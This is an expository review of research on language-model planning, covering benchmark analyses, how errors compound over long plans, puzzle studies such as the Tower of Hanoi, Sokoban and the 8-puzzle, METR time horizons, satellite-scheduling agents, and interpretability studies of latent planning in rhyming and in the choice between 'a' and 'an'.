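Models do much better on some of these questions than on others, perhaps because some are harder or because they draw on different abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They tested 11 open models from Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and IBM's Granite families. The largest had 27 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek R1. The models answered directly, after a chain of thought, or with a scratchpad of text files for recording their search.

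Huang and colleagues analysed the answers with *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each test-taker i has one ability θᵢ and each question j has one difficulty bⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The probability of a correct answer is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is 2 units higher, and 12% when ability is 2 units lower. The method estimates abilities and difficulties together by finding the values that best fit the pattern of right and wrong answers. Here, each combination of a model and a way of answering counts as a separate test-taker.

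With two abilities, each question has two difficulties. One version of the theory adds the abilities together, so strength in one makes up for weakness in the other. Another version multiplies two probabilities:

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ₁ − bⱼ₁) × σ(θᵢ₂ − bⱼ₂).

Suppose a model is 2 units above a question's difficulty on one ability and 2 units below it on the other. Adding the abilities gives a 50% chance of success, while multiplying the separate chances for each ability gives 0.88 × 0.12, or about 11%. If the stronger ability rises by 4 units, the additive formula gives 98%, but the product only reaches 12% because it can't exceed the chance for the weaker ability.

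The product formula with two abilities had the best balance of fit and simplicity. When Huang and colleagues hid some answers and predicted them from the rest, this formula was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the formula with a single ability. The additive formula was no more accurate than the single-ability one. The product formula's improvement is real but modest, and it was measured on only about 30 test-takers, many of which are the same model answering in a different way.

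Huang and colleagues distinguish two abilities. *Operational reasoning* is judging single actions and their immediate effects, and it matters most for validation, progression and applicability. *Structural enumeration* is working out what can or must happen across all possible sequences of actions, and it matters most for reachability, action reachability and landmarks. Applicability demands a lot of both abilities, perhaps because a model gets credit only if it lists every possible action and no others.

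### What improved with size and reasoning

In a regression on the logarithm of model size, operational reasoning rose steeply (coefficient +4.34) and structural enumeration hardly changed (+0.07). Compared with direct answers, chain of thought raised operational reasoning by 1.81 units and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39.

One explanation is that judging an action takes only a few short checks. To decide whether "pick up A" is possible, a model checks whether A is on the table, whether A is clear and whether the hand is empty. A larger model makes fewer mistakes in these checks, and writing them out makes it less likely to skip one. Judging whether a state is reachable can't be reduced to such a short list. In one Logistics problem, Huang and colleagues counted more than 200,000 states at a depth of eight actions, so a model that writes out states one by one covers very few of them.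 It needs a general argument, like the one that rules out "A on A", and a longer chain of thought does not guarantee that it will find one.

The flat result applies to estimated ability, not raw scores. With chain of thought, the models averaged 28.5% on reachability questions, but Qwen3.5-27B got 56.9%, so larger models can do better on them. The statistical analysis attributes most of these gains to operational reasoning, which the questions also require.

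Question format also matters. On yes-or-no questions, the models averaged 76.9% for reachability and 63.0% for action reachability, compared with 2.8% when they had to name an action themselves. Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right if the answers were balanced, but the gap still suggests that much of the difficulty lies in finding a candidate answer.

### Supplying the missing information

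If models fail because they cannot work out what is reachable, giving them that information should help. Huang and colleagues used a classical planner to produce complete lists of reachable facts or actions and put them in the prompt. In another condition, the model wrote a Python program to list them. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

| Question | Chain of thought | With complete list | With its own program |
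|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Landmarks | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Action reachability | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| Applicability | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| Progression | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% |
| Validation | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% |

The list improved accuracy on reachability by 13 points. The gain came from its content, since irrelevant text of the same length had no effect. A list with false entries lowered accuracy by about 23 points, and one with only some of the reachable facts lowered it to 36.9%, probably because the model treated the missing facts as unreachable. The programs failed mostly because the model had described the problem incorrectly in code. Whenever a program enumerated the states correctly, the model gave the right answer.

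Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can use an enumeration but cannot produce one. This conclusion fits the reachability scores better than the other scores. A list of reachable facts does not show which of them every plan needs, so the lack of improvement in landmark scores is unsurprising. The result for action reachability is harder to explain, because the model failed on nine questions out of ten even though it had a list of reachable actions and only needed to name an action that was not on it.

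### What the hidden states contained

A model might also work out an answer internally and fail to state it. To test this, Huang and colleagues showed Qwen3.5 models candidate answers and asked whether each was valid. They then trained a *linear probe* to make the same judgement. The probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's hidden states.

The probe was right 66% of the time on average, and the models' stated judgements only 50%. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model wrong, and in 18% both were wrong. The probe did best on progression, at 88%, and scored 71% on reachability but only about 58% on landmarks and action reachability, so a linear probe could extract less information about those last two from the hidden states.

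The probe has an advantage in this comparison because Huang and colleagues trained it on answers labelled as valid or invalid, while the models had no such training. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it when it answers. Still, the progression result suggests that some errors arise when the model turns its internal representation into a written answer, and better prompting might help there. For landmarks and action reachability, the models seem to hold less information that a prompt could bring out. Explicit prompts to reason about reachability and landmarks helped most of the Qwen models on these questions but made all three Gemma models worse.

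### The scratchpad

The scratchpad let models read and edit files listing states to explore, states already checked, dead ends and candidate answers, the kind of record a search program keeps. The models had up to 20 minutes for each question and could not run code.

Seven of the eight models with a working scratchpad did no better with it than with chain of thought. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% when it answered directly, 62.0% with chain of thought and 53.6% with the scratchpad. It solved 1% of the quarter of questions that required the most structural enumeration. That figure is partly circular, since the difficulty estimates come from how often these same models failed.

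One failure shows how a scratchpad can preserve a mistake. In a Logistics problem, the model had to name an action that could never become possible, and it chose a flight between two airports that the plane could have made immediately. It had inferred which locations were airports from the plane's starting position instead of reading the list in the problem. Its notes included a reminder to check for other airports, but it answered without checking.

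### Larger models

Kokel and colleagues tested several larger models on the same 1,040 questions and found a similar pattern. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 89% on progression, 66% on reachability, 56% on landmarks and 12% on action reachability. More than half of its 16 correct answers on action reachability were "None", meaning every action could eventually become possible. GPT OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, scored 79% on progression and 13% on action reachability. But Kokel and colleagues limited replies to 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for the GPT OSS models, which may have cut off reasoning that these questions need.

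Huang and colleagues did not test the strongest closed models, and they say that larger models may have structural abilities that the ones they tested lack. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans offer some indirect evidence. It beat the best classical planner in Blocksworld but solved only 15 Sokoban tasks, while the planner solved 22. Boxes in Sokoban can get permanently stuck, so a solver has to judge what will still be possible after each push. The gap is consistent with a remaining weakness in judging reachability, although long plans and large grids could also explain it.

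## Keeping a plan on course over many steps

Sokoban plans can run to hundreds of moves, so a model may judge correctly what is reachable and choose a sound sequence of actions, but still make a mistake while carrying it out. For a language model without tools, carrying out a plan means writing each action in turn and keeping track of how it changes the state. In the three-block problem, a model might correctly decide to free A, put B on C and put A on B, but then write "stack B on C" without having picked up B. A validator would reject that plan as well as one that starts with the wrong block, so scores based on valid plans don't separate errors in choosing a plan from errors in carrying it out.

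### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one error ruins the plan. The chance of n correct steps in a row is then pⁿ. An accuracy of 99% per step sounds high, but it gives only a 37% chance of 100 correct steps. With 99.9%, the chance is 90%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

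H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Once accuracy per step is high, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of plan a model can complete. A rise from 99.8% to 99.9% would be hard to detect in a test of single steps, but it increases the plan length a model can complete half the time from about 350 steps to about 690. Sinha and colleagues argue that tests made of short questions can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

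Real tasks often violate the assumption of independence. In Blocksworld, a model that puts a block in the wrong place can move it again with a few extra actions, so pⁿ underestimates the success rate of a model that corrects its mistakes. Several errors can also have one cause. If a model misreads a puzzle at the start, many of its later moves will be wrong, while another attempt that begins with a correct reading may contain no errors. If one error makes the next more likely, accuracy falls as the plan goes on, and a forecast based on the first few steps will be too optimistic.

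### Carrying out a supplied plan

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had nothing to decide, because the researchers chose the words and their order.

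The first experiment tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its trials. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Larger models went more turns without an error than smaller ones, although a single step was already easy for most of the models.

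Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. Either the growing length of the text or the model's own earlier mistakes might have caused this. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect when the history contained no errors, but did worse as the researchers inserted more. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. Training teaches a model to write a likely continuation of the text so far, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

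Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them favor correct answers over likely continuations. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have protected them by letting them start each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns also helped the models without written reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

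Sinha and colleagues also measured the largest number of words that a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 could not exceed six. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the steps were independent, Gemini's accuracy would be about 99.8% per step and GPT-5's about 99.99%, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points would account for an 18-fold difference in length.

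As Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, adding numbers is more forgiving than carrying out most plans, because a model can add them in any order and in groups. Their results show that a model can fail at execution even when it is given the plan, but not how often execution is the cause of failure when the model also has to find the plan.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

That question was at the centre of an argument in the summer of 2025. In June, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player first has to shift the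 n − 1 disks above it to the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them back on top. If T(n) is the smallest number of moves, then

T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1, which gives T(n) = 2ⁿ − 1.

Five disks take 31 moves, ten take 1,023, and twenty take more than a million.

The models reliably solved small Tower of Hanoi puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. As the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took the results as evidence of a basic limit on how these models reason.

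Critics replied that the test itself was partly at fault. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen pointed out that a full list of moves for the largest towers would not fit into the models' output limit, and that the models could write a short program that generates the moves. He also noticed a problem with the river-crossing puzzles, in which several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. The models scored zero for failing to solve puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

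The objection to the river crossings is correct, so those puzzles provide no evidence about reasoning. The objection about output limits holds only for the largest towers. The models were already failing on towers that take 1,023 moves to solve, and listing those moves takes perhaps 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple researchers allowed.

Sinha and colleagues explain those failures differently. They argue that the models must have known the procedure, because they began with long runs of correct moves, but eventually slipped while following it. This would also explain why supplying the algorithm did not help. However, it does not fit every result in the Apple study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a solvable river crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. A simple rule determines each move in the Tower of Hanoi,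 while the river crossing requires the player to work out which passengers to send. The model probably failed the river crossing because it could not find a plan.

### One box in a corridor

In *SokoBench* (January 2026), Monti, Nicolini and colleagues removed nearly all the choices from Sokoban to isolate the effect of length. Their puzzles were corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player solves each one by moving in the same direction until the box reaches the goal. The corridors ranged from 5 to 100 squares, in steps of five. Each appeared in four orientations, and each model tried every map eight times.

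Monti and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, GPT-oss 120B and GPT-5-mini (they call the last one GPT-5 when describing their method, but GPT-5-mini in the results). An answer counted as correct only if it matched the shortest solution exactly. Performance declined consistently once a solution needed more than about 25 moves, and it collapsed almost completely in the longest corridors. GPT-5-mini had an unexplained peak at a length of 50, which they suspect comes from memorisation.

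Unlike the Apple researchers, who found that models gave up early, Monti and colleagues found that models reasoned for longer as the corridor lengthened. In long corridors, the models often repeated the same move or thought until they ran out of tokens. Monti and colleagues' abstract describes the decline as a possible "fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity", but in the paper they attribute it mostly to counting errors. A model can correctly plan to push the box to the right and still fail because it misjudges the number of squares. The maps consist of long rows of identical characters, which language models are known to count badly. A PDDL file avoids this problem by listing every square as a separate object. This may help explain how stronger models wrote valid plans of hundreds of steps in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

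In a second experiment, Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a classical planner to do the searching. They supplied a correct PDDL domain file, and the model wrote the task file for each map. A separate program checked the task file, and the planner solved it. Accuracy now fell more gradually with length, but the overall gain was modest. The model made only seven syntax errors in 320 attempts, so the planner returned a plan in the large majority of cases. But a planner can guarantee a valid plan only for the problem it receives, and many of the plans were too short to get the box to the goal because the task file described the wrong corridor. The model also did worse on vertical corridors, where each square is on a new line, than on horizontal ones.

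### The 8-puzzle with only legal moves

The 8-puzzle is small but requires real choices. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three grid, and the player slides them one at a time into the empty square until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and each can be solved in 31 moves or fewer. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (November 2025), Schepanowski and Ling gave 50 of these positions to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct. The models could not run code.

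When the models had to write the whole solution at once, GPT-5-Thinking did best, with a success rate of 30% when its prompt demonstrated a search procedure. Invalid moves were a common cause of failure. The researchers then gave the models up to three more attempts, continuing from the last valid position, and told them what had gone wrong and how many moves the shortest solution would take. GPT-5-Thinking's success rate rose to 68%. Its successful runs averaged 24 minutes and 49 moves, on puzzles whose shortest solutions averaged 21 moves.

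Finally, Schepanowski and Ling made invalid moves impossible. On each turn the model saw the current board, a list of the legal moves and the move it had just made. It picked one move, a program updated the board, and this repeated for up to 50 moves. None of the four models solved any puzzles. Every attempt by GPT-5-Thinking ended when it returned to an earlier position, as did 92% of Gemini's and 86% of Llama's. GPT-5-mini usually reached the limit of 50 moves, but its roughly 47 valid moves per puzzle brought the tiles only about six squares closer to their places in total.

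Schepanowski and Ling conclude that the models plan badly even when they do not have to work out which moves are legal. But in the last experiment the model picked one move per call, so it had to choose its route again every time, whereas a model that writes a complete solution can choose a route and follow it. The model was also shown only its latest move, so it could not see which positions it had already visited, even though revisiting any of them ended the attempt. GPT-5-Thinking solved 15 of the puzzles in a single reply and none in this format, so its failure seems to reflect the loss of its plan between calls as well as weak planning. A useful further test would have been to give the model a list of visited positions, which search programs usually keep.

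### What a 27-hour time horizon measures

These failures on short puzzles look odd next to the practical work that models now complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures such work by a model's *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure when the leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

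The hours refer to people's working time. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take over each task. It then runs the model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results. If people need time t for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where σ is the same function as in item response theory, β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. A horizon of 27 hours therefore means that the model would be expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It does not mean that the model works for 27 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they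 complete.

METR tries to exclude work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task would be debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

The exact figures are uncertain. When METR (2026) listed the measure's limitations in January, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Long tasks are expensive to time, and only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the set METR (2026) introduced that month had measured human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times would change the horizons by a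 factor of 2.3 in either direction, but would change the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The difficulty of a tenfold increase in the horizon also depends on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for models hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

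Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in the November tests, models designed AI evaluations, and METR staff judged none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

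### Long work without looking far ahead

A time horizon measures the amount of skilled labour in a task. Much of that labour may consist of short cycles of making a change, running a test and fixing what broke, so even a precise time horizon would not measure how far ahead a model plans.

Errors compound much more slowly in such work. Take a job with 100 stages and a model that gets each stage right 90% of the time. Without checks, it has a 0.003% chance of finishing without an error. Suppose instead that a test exposes every failure and the model can try each stage up to three times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of passing a stage is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%, and the chance of completing all 100 is 90%. The model achieves this without becoming more accurate on each attempt or thinking beyond the current stage. Voting among several answers at each stage can reduce errors in a similar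 way.

A model that keeps notes on what it has tried can avoid loops like those the models made in the 8-puzzle, and it can resume work after the earlier text is no longer in view. Tools take over operations that models perform unreliably over many steps, such as counting the squares of a corridor or adding 2,000 numbers, which a program can do without error.

METR's agents work this way, with a scaffold that gives them tools and runs them through many steps. Their failures also do not seem to come from random slips. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task were a long series of steps with the same small risk of a fatal error, most tasks of similar length would have mixed results. It seems that the model either had or lacked what a particular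 task required, and could often recover from smaller errors.

Repeated testing works only if mistakes show up soon and the model can undo them. A program can pass every local test and still become unusable months later because of an early design decision, and a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban cannot be moved out. Some long software tasks surely involve such decisions, but the time horizon does not distinguish these tasks from ones a model can complete by fixing mistakes as they appear. Evidence of deep planning would have to come from tasks where a bad early choice has consequences that appear late and cannot be undone.

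### Scheduling space missions

Space missions have many interacting constraints, and a validator can check the plans. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in January 2026 as AstroReason-Bench, tested models on seven kinds of mission-planning problem. One case might involve more than 20 satellites and nearly 2,000 requested observations over 12 hours. A valid plan has to respect the satellites' orbits, turning speeds, energy supplies and other limits. It also gets a score for how much it achieves, since an empty schedule can be valid.

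Each model ran in a scaffold for up to two hours, with scientific software and a verifier it could call while working, but no ready-made planner for the problem. The table compares the best of five such systems with the best available results from specialised solvers. Higher scores are better.

| Problem | Best model | Model's score | Solvers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Earth observations | GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | 76.0 |
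| Covering whole regions with images | Kimi K2.6 | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Adding relay satellites to a network | GPT-5.4 | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Designing a constellation that revisits targets often | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Sharing out time on ground antennas | GPT-5.4 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Selecting photographs | GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Taking pairs of images for 3D views | GPT-5.4 | 68.9 | 96.1 |

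The best system outscored the solvers on four of the seven problems, but each problem had only five cases, and choosing the best of five systems after the fact favours the models. The solvers' results are also not proven to be optimal. Still, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 produced valid plans in all 35 cases, which would be very unlikely if they had written out long schedules with the same risk of error at each action.

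In the successful runs that Wang and colleagues inspected, the models often wrote a solver for the specific case and improved it using the verifier's feedback. While designing a satellite constellation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its own program for calculating orbits. The verifier reported that a satellite was pointing 30.041 degrees from vertical, over the limit of 30. The model concluded that its calculation did not match the verifier's, replaced it with a more exact one and submitted a valid design. In a relay problem, another run kept a working plan as a fallback and focused its search on the periods when the network was still failing to serve customers.

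The programs searched through thousands of possible observations. The models worked out what the problem was, chose a method, wrote the code and decided what to fix next. That work is demanding and involves some planning, but a high score does not show that a model could predict the consequences of a long sequence of satellite manoeuvres.

Systems that ignored the feedback did badly. Claude Opus 4.6 never called the verifier in the five regional coverage cases and averaged 21.2, against more than 70 for GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, which called it in every case. But feedback did not guarantee success. DeepSeek V4 Pro called the verifier an average of 47 times per case on the paired images and scored only 13. Some runs on that problem failed because the model misunderstood the task, wrote a checker for its own version and accepted a plan that the official verifier rejected. Unclear instructions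 about which direction counted as positive contributed to some of the other failures.

Wang and colleagues also gave two of the weaker systems notes from earlier runs on practice cases. The notes described kinds of plan worth trying, scores to aim for and ways to repair common faults. Both systems improved on regional coverage and relay satellites. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more than MiniMax M2.7, which was less able to turn the methods in the notes into working code.

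## Planning inside the network before words are written

The models in AstroAgentBench did most of their searching in programs that anyone can read. When a model answers immediately, any planning has to happen inside the network. So far researchers have mostly looked for this planning in problems much easier than scheduling satellites, such as finding a rhyme or choosing between "a" and "an".

### Why a next-token predictor might look ahead

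Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to each token that actually comes next, but it can also lead the network to compute information useful for later tokens. In a transformer, the computation at each token can use the representations of all earlier ones. If the model predicts the 28th token badly, training therefore also adjusts what the network computes at the 20th. This can favour storing information at token 20 that helps predict token 28, even if it is useless for predicting token 21.

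In *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, Wu and colleagues (2024) use the term *pre-caching* for computation at one token that prepares for later ones. The network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so pre-caching leaves less for predicting the next token. Their alternative explanation is *breadcrumbs*, meaning that information useful for the next token also happens to help with later ones. In an article about a trial, for example, a representation of the legal topic helps to predict the next word and many words after it, even if the network does nothing to prepare for those later words.

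Wu and colleagues tried to tell these apart using *myopic* training, in which errors on later tokens cannot change earlier computations. A model that depends on pre-caching should do much worse when trained this way. Ordinary transformers learned to pre-cache on an artificial task that requires it. On natural text, the researchers found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but more in larger models.

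Any study that only predicts later words from hidden states may be detecting breadcrumbs, meaning information useful for the next token that also helps predict later ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes such a predictor for Google's Gemma 2, covering tokens up to five positions further ahead. The predictor relied less on pre-cached information than on information directly useful for the next token, so its success was mostly not evidence that Gemma 2 had prepared for later tokens.

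The task also affects how far ahead the useful information extends. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from a formal grammar held information mainly about the next few tokens. Models trained to find paths through a graph held more information about distant tokens, which makes sense because a wrong turn may not matter until several steps later.

### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

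Rhyming poetry is a convenient test of planning because the rhyme comes at a predictable place, several words ahead. A model could write most of the line and then pick a word that rhymes, or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To see how the model produced this line, they used a *transcoder*, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline, the token that ends the first line, before the model had written any of the second.

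They then suppressed both features and added one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the final word, but only when they did it at the newline token. The rest of the line changed too. The "rabbit" feature had promoted features for comparisons, which led to the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a line suited to "habit" instead.

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time. That figure may be slightly high, since one of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare". *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that the Anthropic researchers found features for the planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some of these features or the model does not always plan.

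### Measuring the effect in 23 models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this experiment on Claude, and training a transcoder takes a lot of compute. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs less compute and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divide planning for a word into two parts. *Forward planning* creates a representation of the word before it is due. *Backward planning* uses that representation to choose the words in between. Planning succeeds if the representation influences the later word and the words in between make that word more likely.

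Their method changes the representation of a single token. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they collected 85 first lines and averaged the model's hidden states at one position, either the last word or the newline. To move a poem from family A to family B, they add the vector

v = 1.5 × (average state for B − average state for A)

to the hidden state at that position, in one layer. The model then writes the second line without further interference.

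If the new line rhymes with B, the altered state must have influenced a word several tokens later, which the researchers take as evidence of forward planning. In most models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The exceptions were two small models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

To measure backward planning, the researchers delete the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then ask the model to fill in the missing word. Someone who reads only "And stood for years, enduring every" might well guess "trick", although nothing in those words requires a rhyme with "brick". If the model wrote the line to suit its rhyme, its guesses should belong to the right rhyme family more often than chance. This was true of all 23 models. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original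 one.

In one example, steering Gemma 2 9B towards a different rhyme changed its line well before the rhyming word. After a first line ending in "wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in questions that either of two nouns could answer, such as "an eye" or "a heart". Altering the models' internal state at the question mark changed both which noun they gave and how often they wrote "a" or "an" before it. They conclude that implicit planning is a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

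That conclusion is stronger than the rhyming results justify. In most of the models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. That word determines which rhymes are correct, so altering its representation is much like altering the prompt. A model that computed the rhyme only at the end of the second line, by attending back to the first, would respond the same way. The fill-in test is better evidence, but a line about night and darkness may lead to "light" because of its subject. The averaged states could carry some of this meaning along with the sound.

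### Where the rhyme is stored, and in which models

The newline has no sound of its own, so if changing the network's internal state at the newline changes the rhyme, the network must have moved information there and must be using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for both the information and its use in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters.

Researchers first trained linear probes on couplets to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the newline. The probes did better in larger models. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies, so the information the probes found in couplets was specific to the rhyming task.

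They then used *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state with the one the model computed for a different prompt, here a line with another rhyme. Patching the newline changed the rhyme in only one of their models, Gemma 3 27B. In that model, patching the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30, where patching the newline started to work. Most of the information seems to pass through five attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another. These results come from five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer was 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%).

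| Model | Effect of changing the last word of line one | Effect of changing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | None in the poem tested | Changes the rhyme |
| Gemma 2 9B (Maar and colleagues) | Changes the rhyme | Changes the rhyme, slightly less often |
| Gemma 3 27B (Ma and Rui) | Changes the rhyme, in early layers | Changes the rhyme, in later layers |
| Qwen3 32B (Ma and Rui) | Changes the rhyme | Almost none |
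| Llama 3.1 70B (Ma and Rui) | Changes the rhyme | Almost none |

Size alone cannot explain this pattern, because Llama 3.1 70B is the largest of the four open models. The probes also worked on it and on Qwen3 32B, although neither model used the information the probes detected. Anyone relying on probes alone would have concluded that all the models plan at the newline.

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that the planning site Anthropic found at the newline also exists in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In July, Jacopin added a correction saying that the newline had no effect and that the effective position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyming word. An effect at that position is as compatible with improvisation as with planning.

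In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin ended the prompt at the newline, so that the model had to write a whole line. Adding a feature for a new word at the newline made that word the first in the line in 703 of 720 samples from Gemma 2 2B, but did not change the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the added word and keeps the original rhyme. Replacing the model's entire internal state at the newline with one from a poem with a different rhyme did no better. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance.

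Jacopin describes this as a failure to recover the plan, not a refutation of Anthropic's result. The models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method for finding features was different. Jacopin also tried Maar and colleagues' steering method and found that the vectors differed about tenfold in size between models, so comparisons that use the same multiplier for every model are unreliable.

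### How much backward planning there is

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use a stricter standard, counting a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write both the later word and a context that suits it. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas". But it would write "is" next whatever the capital was called, so the representation does not affect the wording before the answer and does not count as a plan.

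The choice between "a" and "an" can meet this standard. To choose "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Models that had correctly chosen "an" did worse when the researchers switched off the features for the planned noun. In cases where a model had failed, it did much better when they made these features five times stronger, even at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

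Smaller models could compute the later word without using it to choose the verb before it. For example, they could calculate that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

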